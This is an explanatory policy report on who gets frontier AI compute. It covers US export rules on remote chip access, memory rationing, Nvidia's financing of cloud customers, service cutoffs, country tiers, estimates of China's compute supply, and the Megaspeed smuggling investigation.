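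The import figures give some support to BIS's concern. McGuire said that every country on the list except Brazil was among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips and imported far more than the size of its economy would suggest. Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Singapore provided almost 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI lab has its headquarters there. Singapore's share of revenue is weak evidence of where the chips went, because Nvidia has said that many customers use Singapore only for billing. A country can also import many chips for legitimate data centres that serve foreigners.

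Recipients with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, don't need the new country licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence to get the same chips. The rental limit still applies to the American company, so it can't freely provide thousands of those chips to Chinese customers.

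McGuire expects smuggling to move to countries that aren't on the list, such as Bhutan or Nepal. He would like Washington to have at least some information about every purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS can add more countries to the list and has warned that it may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if governments tolerate evasion. A week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

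### Closing the route through chip factories

Instead of buying or renting Nvidia chips, a Chinese company could design its own and have TSMC or Samsung make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled accelerator. They could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer, the designer qualified as "authorised", or certain factories or packaging companies attested to the finished chip's features, such as its transistor count.

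The November rule removes the attestation options for chip designers from China and the other countries in restricted groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as well as from Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries. McGuire gives the example of Xiaomi, which would now need a licence to have TSMC make a 3-nanometre smartphone chip, even though such a chip is not a data-centre accelerator. He thinks this is necessary because Chinese companies have lied about what they were ordering. The rule could also help American sellers of phone chips such as Qualcomm, so Chinese companies may see it as protectionism as well as a security measure.

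The restriction also affects some American allies. Only designers from Taiwan and two favoured groups of countries can qualify as authorised, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israel is in neither group. Israeli companies that design advanced accelerators face immediate disruption unless they already have individual approval. In April, BIS (2026) had extended a deadline in the approval scheme to 31 December to give designers more time to apply, and some may have been relying on the extension.

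### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS bases the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of items within foreign countries. Renting out a chip does not clearly count as any of these, since the customer sends in data and receives results while the chip stays in the same rack under the same owner. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to the regulations, because the provider didn't ship or transmit any controlled item to the user.

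The rule gets around this by controlling the hardware instead of the service. BIS says switching a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. This has some basis in the existing regulations, which define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. Export controls have also long restricted what buyers may do with sensitive goods.

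BIS's case is weaker because the government previously seemed to think it needed a new law. BIS supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Fedasiuk, who supports the rule, said that Commerce considered controlling computing power in the mid-2000s but that its lawyers concluded it lacked the authority. A court might treat these earlier positions as evidence against the new one, although they don't settle what the 2018 Act means.

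BIS also claims that part of the prohibition has applied since 2023, when exporters began to need a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this requirement always covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, meaning one that used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

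Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claim about past deployments "significant but contestable". National Law Review is more openly sceptical, because companies had apparently understood the 2023 rule to permit rentals and BIS had not enforced it otherwise. McGuire welcomes the claim because it could let the government prosecute Megaspeed for renting out chips without having to prove that it smuggled any. The claim seems harder to defend than the new limit, because companies can argue that they had no fair warning.

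Companies have limited ways to challenge either. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used the 2018 Act to issue the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment. The Act also exempts export controls from the ordinary procedure for suing over federal regulations. A company could still dispute BIS's authority when defending itself against a penalty, but few would want to risk their supply of chips to test this.

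### Why data centres in Virginia are outside the rule

The rental limit doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, and the regulations count a transfer as "in-country" only if it happens inside a foreign country. BIS also refers specifically to foreign data centres in its notes to the rule. Under this rule, a Chinese company that can no longer rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia could therefore rent them in Virginia.

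McGuire calls this a "huge loophole" and predicts that Chinese companies will move their work to Northern Virginia. He thinks Commerce already has the authority to stop them. That authority is less certain than its authority over chips abroad, because BIS couldn't use the same argument about exports and transfers. Congress could settle the question by passing a law on remote access.

The move may also be slower than McGuire suggests. Chinese companies would have to compete with other customers for space in American data centres, and grid delays and Loudoun County's pause on new applications make it harder to add more. American authorities could monitor and cut off a customer in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia. Chinese companies' access to American data centres is a serious gap in a policy of denial, but a government that mainly wanted to monitor Chinese AI development might prefer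 it to happen in the United States.

### Will the rule last?

Members of Congress who favour stricter controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Fedasiuk also supported the rule but said that everything would depend on enforcement. He expects compliance to cost little, because a data centre should already know who its customers are.

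Holland & Knight expects a significant burden. Both estimates may be right, but for different companies. A large cloud provider that already verifies its customers may only need to collect some ownership records, but a server seller has to get those records from another company and judge whether they are complete. Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. That argument is stronger if Chinese companies can soon turn to good alternatives that they would not have bought otherwise.

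Julian Gewirtz, another former official on Biden's National Security Council, thought the unusual credit to the Treasury and the council was meant to show that the rule had powerful support and would last. He worried that Trump, who was about to travel to China, seemed hardly aware of it. After the reversals on the H20 and H200, Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask for another. On 1 December Holland & Knight still described the rule as in force and unchanged. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its decisions on the data centres that must apply by February will give the first real indication of how many Chinese customers it intends to refuse.

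## Who gets frontier compute when supply is short or rationed?

When supply is short, frontier compute goes mostly to buyers who can commit large sums years ahead, or who have a backer such as Nvidia to vouch for them. Buyers in many countries also need permission from the US government. Even buyers who get access can lose it, because cloud providers and AI developers can often end a contract with a few months' notice, and a government order can end access immediately.

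### How the memory shortage decides who can build

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can't make enough memory for all the data centres companies want to build. On its July 2026 earnings call, Samsung said the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*).

Buyers used to renew their memory contracts every quarter or every year. In April, CNews' *Крупные производители микросхем заставляют облачных и GPU-гигантов перейти на долгосрочные контракты* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were moving large cloud companies to contracts of three to five years, and GPU makers to three-year ones. Some contracts set a minimum price that the customer must pay even if the market price falls below it. Customers also pay part of the price in advance, and the memory makers can spend that money on new factories.

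Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that by July Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five large data-centre customers and was close to agreement with five more. Samsung planned to put 60 to 70% of its capacity under such binding contracts. Han (2026) cited industry sources in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* who said that by August manufacturers had finished many of their negotiations over who would get the next year's output.

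林, in *三大記憶體廠2027年產能提前售罄 恐成史上最缺一年*, an article for a Taiwanese financial news site, describes how memory makers are allocating their 2027 output. Buyers offer deposits, and each maker decides internally how much memory each buyer gets, usually 60 to 70% of what the buyer first asked for. Some smaller buyers received an allocation without a long contract, but others didn't know about the negotiations because those taking part kept quiet to avoid attracting competitors. Buyers without an allocation may find nothing to buy in 2027. These figures come from people in the industry, and buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the real shortfall is probably smaller than 30 to 40%.

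A chip designer can build only as many accelerators as its scarcest part allows:

Accelerators = min(L, P, M/m)

Here L is the number of logic chips the designer can get, P is the number of chips TSMC or another company can package for it, M is the number of memory stacks, and m is the number of stacks in each accelerator. Suppose a designer has booked logic chips and packaging for 100,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. It asks for 800,000 stacks but receives 65%, or 520,000. It can finish only 65,000 accelerators, and the other 35,000 logic chips sit unused until more memory arrives. A competitor with the same budget that signed a long-term memory contract in time might finish all 100,000.

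Normally, a memory buyer that Micron turned away could go to Samsung or SK Hynix. During a shortage, those companies have already sold their output, so even the smallest of the three can delay a project by refusing an order. The shortage gives each supplier some of the power that normally comes with a much larger market share.

So far, the memory makers seem to have used this power mainly to raise their income and protect themselves against the next fall in prices. They favour cloud and AI companies over makers of phones and personal computers. The chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, told 林 that in 2027 high-bandwidth memory and AI servers would take about 70% of the capacity for DRAM, the main type of working memory.

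TSMC also takes advance payments from customers to retain capacity, and has recorded them in its accounts since the chip shortage of 2021. A young company with a good chip design therefore needs a lot of cash before it has anything to sell.

### Nvidia as buyer, lender and seller

Nvidia has more cash than any of its challengers and has used it to reserve supply. Its commitments to buy future supply rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). The new total is more than three times Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Nvidia may only want enough memory for its own products, but AMD and start-ups can't buy the memory it reserves.

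Cloud companies then compete for the finished accelerators. Customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, Nvidia's interim chief executive Colette Kress said in November. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). At these prices, early delivery is worth a lot of money. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that weren't ready. The readiness criterion is less neutral than it sounds, because Nvidia also helps some customers get ready.

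Nvidia often guarantees the leases of young cloud companies, because data centre owners may not want a tenant that could go bankrupt long before the lease ends. In late 2025, Nvidia promised to pay up to $860 million over five years if one such partner failed to meet its obligations. The partner put about $470 million in escrow, and Nvidia could use the site itself or sublet it after a default, according to ServerNews' *Помимо циклических сделок NVIDIA теперь раздаёт партнёрам и «кредиты доверия»*. Nvidia had also agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave, another young cloud company, couldn't sell.

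By November 2026, Nvidia could owe as much as $118 billion under its guarantees. Most of this, up to $105 billion, is for a nine-building, 4.25-gigawatt complex in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The guarantee for each building begins only when the building is ready, and the first should take effect in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Nvidia said it had not yet had to pay anything under its guarantees. With some exceptions, the buildings will house only Nvidia equipment. If OpenAI pays its rent, Nvidia will have kept competing chips out of most of the site for two decades at little cost.

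Nvidia also owns stakes in some of its customers. Its holdings in private companies were worth $65.5 billion in November, up from $22 billion in January, according to UA.News' *Value of Nvidia's stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*, which cites TechCrunch. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and cloud companies such as Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Business Today, put Nvidia's lease guarantees and promises to cover unsold cloud capacity at $164.5 billion. That is well above Nvidia's own figure for guarantees, possibly because the two totals include different promises.

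Kress called Nvidia's support for smaller cloud companies "disciplined and selective". Daniel Newman, an industry analyst quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But 'Disciplined'*, thinks Nvidia is betting on these companies because they won't design their own chips. Google and Microsoft already design theirs, so they can threaten to buy less from Nvidia. A smaller company that depends on Nvidia for both chips and credit has much less bargaining power.

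None of this shows that Nvidia withholds chips from customers who also use its competitors' products. Google and Microsoft were among the first cloud providers to run Nvidia's newest system, Rubin. But Nvidia's money affects which smaller companies survive long enough to become large customers.

### Renting from a competitor

Many AI developers rent their chips from companies that also develop AI. Google sells time on its own chips and trains its Gemini models on them. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, told prospective shareholders in May that it was training its model Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity to Anthropic there and at the older Colossus site (filing quoted in Willison, 2026).

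Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either company can leave with 90 days' notice. That notice period covers only about $3.75 billion of payments at the full monthly rate, so the contract is much less secure than its total value suggests.

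If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace a very large amount of computing power while rents were rising. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year unless it found another tenant, so it has a good reason to continue the contract. That reason would weaken if Grok attracted enough users to need the chips, because SpaceX might then make more money by using them itself and could end the contract without any hostility to Anthropic.

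### How a provider withdraws service

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, on 12 November. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks before the announcement, and OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed but said that Cursor would not get future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

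OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. The cutoff would have been incomplete, though, because programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly through their own accounts.

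The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra. OpenAI said it had obtained stronger protections over how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*), so outsiders can't tell how much each side gave up. But OpenAI seems to have got better terms by threatening to leave, much as the coercion model described earlier predicts.

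A government can quickly force a provider to withdraw service. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use in cybersecurity, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

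The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and took effect immediately. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, though its other models stayed available. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June.

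Both cases concern models rather than chips, but the Anthropic case shows a problem that could also affect a cloud provider. The government had the authority to order the company to cut off particular users, but the company lacked the records to cut off only those users.

### What contracts and competition law allow

A provider's freedom to end a customer's contract depends first on the contract's terms. The Cursor contract allowed cancellation after a change of ownership, and the SpaceX contract allowed it after 90 days' notice. Providers can usually also suspend a customer who breaks their terms of service. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for a longer notice period or a guaranteed term, but a small customer in a shortage may have to accept whatever the provider offers.

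Competition law does little to prevent a refusal to supply. American courts generally let a company choose its customers, with narrow exceptions for monopolists. European law is stricter with dominant companies, but under the Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a competitor generally has to show that it can't do without the service, that a refusal would probably leave it unable to compete, and that the provider has no good justification. Cursor would have struggled to meet this test because it could offer its users other companies' models. A memory maker could also defend a refusal by saying it had nothing left to sell.

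Nvidia's investments and guarantees raise a different concern, because they could shut out competing chip designers without any refusal to sell. The OECD reported in 2025 that cross-holdings and investment partnerships were increasing across the supply chain, which already had few suppliers at each level. It warned that a company could use such partnerships to extend a strong position in one market into another. Many of the deals are too small, or give the investor too little control, to trigger a merger review. Authorities in OECD countries had taken little enforcement action when the report came out, although some investigations were under way.

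### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has rationed computers by country before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration argued for years over whether to let India buy a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray machine, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. Officials decided such cases one at a time. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace this approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system that divided countries into what commentators called three tiers.

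| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Almost unrestricted for companies based there |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national limit, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Almost none |

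The limit for each tier 2 country was 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027. At the H100's score of 15,832, this works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards the limit, so most universities and ordinary businesses would have been unaffected. A company based in a tier 2 country could apply to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met US security standards.

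Cloud providers from tier 1 countries could get general approval to build abroad. They then had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any single tier 2 country. American providers had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits would have kept most frontier training in the United States and allied countries, even if land and electricity were cheaper elsewhere.

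The US AI Diffusion Rule gave China no way to qualify for advanced AI chips, but a company in a second-tier country such as India or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could get more of them by meeting published conditions. Many governments still resented being placed in the second tier. That tier included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, even though they share a single market with the ten in the first.

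The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

### Chips by bilateral agreement

That same week, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. The UAE and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of the computing. The UAE also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Press reports described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Saudi Arabia set up an AI company, Humain, which announced large orders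 from Nvidia.

The first approvals for the Gulf companies themselves were much smaller and took six months. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, each company can buy roughly 1.9 billion TPP. This is about 2.4 times the basic limit that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country over three years, but less than an approved company could eventually have bought under that rule. The bilateral deals were therefore less generous than they first appeared.

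Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could work out from the conditions roughly how many chips its companies might buy. The bilateral agreements made access depend more on what a government could offer. The Gulf states could offer much more than Kenya or Peru. They had capital and plenty of energy, at a time when American developers were waiting years for grid connections, and they were willing to limit their ties with Chinese technology companies.

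Bilateral terms are also easier to change. BIS's November 2026 rule imposed new licence requirements on five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but officials presume approval for the UAE. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed technology agreements with the United States in late 2025. The agreements didn't set chip quotas, and the three countries could already buy chips with few restrictions.

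### What can a country without a chokepoint do?

Most governments can't build a replacement for TSMC or Nvidia, and the Tony Blair Institute's framework for such "middle powers" mainly helps them decide which dependencies to leave alone. Governments using it consider how exposed the country is to losing a technology, how important the technology is to security and the economy, and whether they could realistically do anything about the dependence. Sim and colleagues use expert judgement instead of a formula, so two governments might score the same technology differently.

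British cloud computing scores high on exposure and importance but low on feasibility. Hospitals, banks and government departments depend on Amazon and Microsoft. UKCloud, a British-owned provider, collapsed, and the share held by European and other allied providers fell from about 26% in 2017 to 10%. Britain makes up only about 3% of world demand for cloud services, so threatening to switch providers wouldn't put much pressure on them.

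Sim and colleagues therefore recommend "managed dependence", in which Britain would protect its most sensitive uses, require providers to make data easier to move, and work with the European Union on common standards and purchasing. They admit this would only partly help, because many customers have built their systems around features that only one provider offers.

Being able to switch cloud providers is a sensible precaution against high prices or an outage at one company. It would help much less against an order from the US government, because Amazon and Microsoft are both American and a customer who moved between them would still be subject to that order. Keeping a few essential services on British-owned machines would help more, provided that Britain bought the chips before it needed them. This may be enough for a close ally, but a country with worse relations with Washington would need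 more protection.

Singapore has more options because it can use AI models without training them from scratch. It made SEA-LION, which handles Southeast Asian languages, by adapting two open-weight models, Qwen from China and Llama from the United States. The original developers can't take back a model that Singapore has already downloaded. But Singapore still needs chips to run it, and the November rule made those harder to get.

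Countries can also pool their demand. The Cairo Review suggests that Middle Eastern and North African governments buy AI infrastructure together and share research centres. A joint order might be large enough to secure the long contracts that memory makers now prefer, but the governments would have to agree on where to put the machines and who could use them.

In the longer term, the European Union could become important in a technology that no one dominates yet. Sim and colleagues suggest quantum computing, for which it already makes specialised lasers and cooling equipment. But the Dutch experience with ASML suggests that owning a chokepoint would bring less freedom than Europeans might hope. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence, and American policy has influenced its decisions about who may buy ASML's machines.

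### Is it fair to ration compute by country?

One of the Cairo Review's three arguments that such rationing is unjust draws on the philosopher Aaron James, who holds that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. James argues that strict intellectual property rules can be fair among rich countries but unfair to poor ones that have little to protect. Similarly, controls aimed at China may further disadvantage developing countries, even though those countries did nothing to provoke the controls.

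Another argument draws on Laura Valentini, who holds that people who coerce others owe them a justification they could accept. Foreign users have no vote in the United States, yet American officials and companies can cut them off. The last argument follows Charles Beitz, who thinks countries with closely connected economies have duties to share essential resources fairly. The Cairo Review extends this to AI infrastructure because it may become as necessary for development as energy or water. This step is the most disputable because people have to invest in chips before there are any to share, and they would invest less if they expected to be made to give them away.

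Supporters of the controls reply that advanced computing can help an adversary design weapons, analyse intelligence and break into computer systems. They also argue that a comfortable American lead gives developers time to make AI safe instead of racing to release it. If that is right, people in countries with fewer chips benefit from the controls too.

The Cairo Review objects that claims of justice may be strict requirements, not just interests to weigh against security. It also questions whether the controls work, and warns that a government with such broad powers could use them to protect its own industry or pressure other countries. The H20 and H200 negotiations make this last concern credible.

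The strength of each side's case depends on the size of the purchase. The security argument is strong for a cluster of 50,000 chips in a country with weak export controls, because it could be used to train a powerful model for someone else. That argument is much weaker for a university that wants 500 chips, and the Diffusion Rule exempted orders of that size. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, so the poorest countries would have run out of money long before they reached the limit. They have more to fear from rising rents for compute and from memory makers that sell first to customers who can pay years in advance.

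The fairness objection is stronger for countries such as India and Brazil, which could afford large clusters but can't be sure that Washington will let them buy the chips. The security argument can justify asking them to guard the chips and report who uses them, but not giving another country better terms because it has more money to invest in the United States.

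## How much has denial cost Chinese AI developers?

Chinese AI developers have far less computing power than their American competitors, but their best models are only about six months behind. Export controls explain only part of the shortage, because American companies also spend much more on data centres. To estimate that part, researchers need to know how much computing power Chinese companies have, and the researchers' figures differ widely.

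### Licensed imports and stockpiles

Chinese companies import chips under licence, obtain diverted ones, rent machines abroad and buy chips designed in China. The chips they stockpile came from the same sources, so adding stockpiles separately would count those chips twice.

Companies stockpile when they expect tighter rules. KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) cites a report that leading Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion of Nvidia H20 chips in the first three months of 2025. The US government had prepared restrictions on the H20, shelved them in early April and imposed them later that month, so some of these chips may never have arrived.

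Analysts usually convert different chips into an equivalent number of H100s, and the result depends on what they measure. At an illustrative price of $12,000 each, $16 billion would buy about 1.33 million H20s. By processing performance, these are worth

1,330,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 199,000 H100s

The same chips are equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s in memory speed, which is sometimes a more useful measure for estimating how many users they can serve.

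Recent licences have added little to China's stock of AI chips. The Trump administration cleared about 900,000 AI chips for Chinese technology companies, according to a House committee finding cited by Business Today, but clearance does not guarantee delivery. In January 2026, just as Washington relaxed its policy on the H200, Chinese customs officers were told to block it, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). The American terms required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their foreign operations. In April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage got worse, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

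### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

ChinaTalk has changed its estimate of the share of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad several times. It put the share at more than a third in April 2026 and at two-fifths when the November rule came out. Later that month, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model of China's supply and estimated about a fifth.

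ChinaTalk's new estimate of the rented share rises from about a fifth to about a third if one counts only computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. This narrower total includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, and rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese ones. ChinaTalk puts rented frontier capacity at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Chinese developers would then have about 3.6 million H100-equivalents of frontier capacity, including what they rent. If the 1.2 million is also a fifth of all their computing power, they have about 6 million in total. ChinaTalk warns readers to treat its numbers as illustrative.

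Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks large data centres, including sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. It found that capacity at these sites grew by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the foreign capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. Researchers can estimate a building's capacity from outside, but they generally have to infer who rents the machines. They may also miss customers who rent small amounts from many providers.

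Other estimates are close to ChinaTalk's new one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, accepts a fifth and thinks the share could have reached a third in 2027 as new data centres opened (*Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*). The original estimate of two-fifths therefore looks too high as a share of the total, though it is close to the share of frontier capacity.

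### How many chips were diverted?

Estimates of diversion are even less reliable, because there are no published sales figures for smuggled chips. Jefferies' *GREED & fear* report of 19 November 2026 put the number of diverted Nvidia chips at up to 240,000. Business Today says this covers the period since sanctions began in 2024, but the main chip controls began in October 2022, so it isn't clear which years Jefferies counted. The Institute for Progress thinks smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's computing power.

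These two estimates are hard to reconcile. The Institute's share, a fifth of 6 million H100-equivalents, is 1.2 million. Jefferies' 240,000 chips would equal only about 820,000 H100s even if all of them were B300s, each worth about 3.4 H100s by processing performance. Both estimates could be right if China's total supply were closer to 4 million H100-equivalents and most of the diverted chips were new models. Otherwise, Jefferies has missed many chips or the Institute's share is too high.

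Court cases confirm that smuggling happens but don't show how much of it there is. In a joint statement in November, the Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. The charges are still allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found.

### What Chinese chips add

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of accelerators, plans to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that even if Huawei produced 2 million AI chips that year, a generous assumption, they would provide only 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Huawei's share of the Chinese market is much larger, about a fifth in 2025, because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere.

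Huawei has put many of its chips in one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch calculates that the data centre has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Estimates of Chinese production can include chips that Chinese companies obtained from TSMC by concealing the chips' purpose. Those chips add to China's stock but are little evidence of what its own factories can produce.

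### The Megaspeed case

The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell rented chips from smuggled ones. It started in 2023 as the foreign unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year (Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Later reports put its purchases at $7.5 billion or more. Its data centres in Southeast Asia reportedly served Alibaba and other Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress estimates that it rented them about 86,000 GPUs, which would be 7% to 24% of ChinaTalk's rented total, depending on how new the chips were.

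Companies generally believed such rentals were legal before the November rule. US investigators were instead looking into whether some of the chips had gone to China. People familiar with the case told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed had arranged for billions of dollars' worth to go there. Megaspeed denies this. It says inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, and that Singapore closed its investigation without taking action.

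Nvidia told the US government that it had found Megaspeed's hardware where it was supposed to be. But trade records suggested that the inventory left out 50,000 chips sold through Nvidia's hardware partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but wouldn't say how many chips it found there. The discrepancy doesn't prove that any chips went to China, but it equals a fifth of Jefferies' estimate for all diversion, so one company's records could change the national figure considerably.

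Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation but had announced no charges against Megaspeed as of the November statement.

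In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask about the Megaspeed case, according to news reports. In the following weeks, BIS investigators learned that they needed Kessler's approval to contact Nvidia, a restriction that applied to no other chipmaker, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Late that year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. People familiar with the matter said BIS already had enough evidence to act. BIS says it follows proper procedure in all its enforcement.

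NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that the sequence of events doesn't show that Nvidia's call caused the transfer of the case or got Nvidia better treatment. Prosecutors may want a regulator to wait to avoid disturbing a criminal investigation, but that wouldn't explain why investigators needed special permission to contact Nvidia.

In November 2026 Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which raised a possible conflict of interest in Nvidia's dealings with the company. Some US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and the US attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). Nvidia says its general counsel didn't know about the relationship when he made the call.

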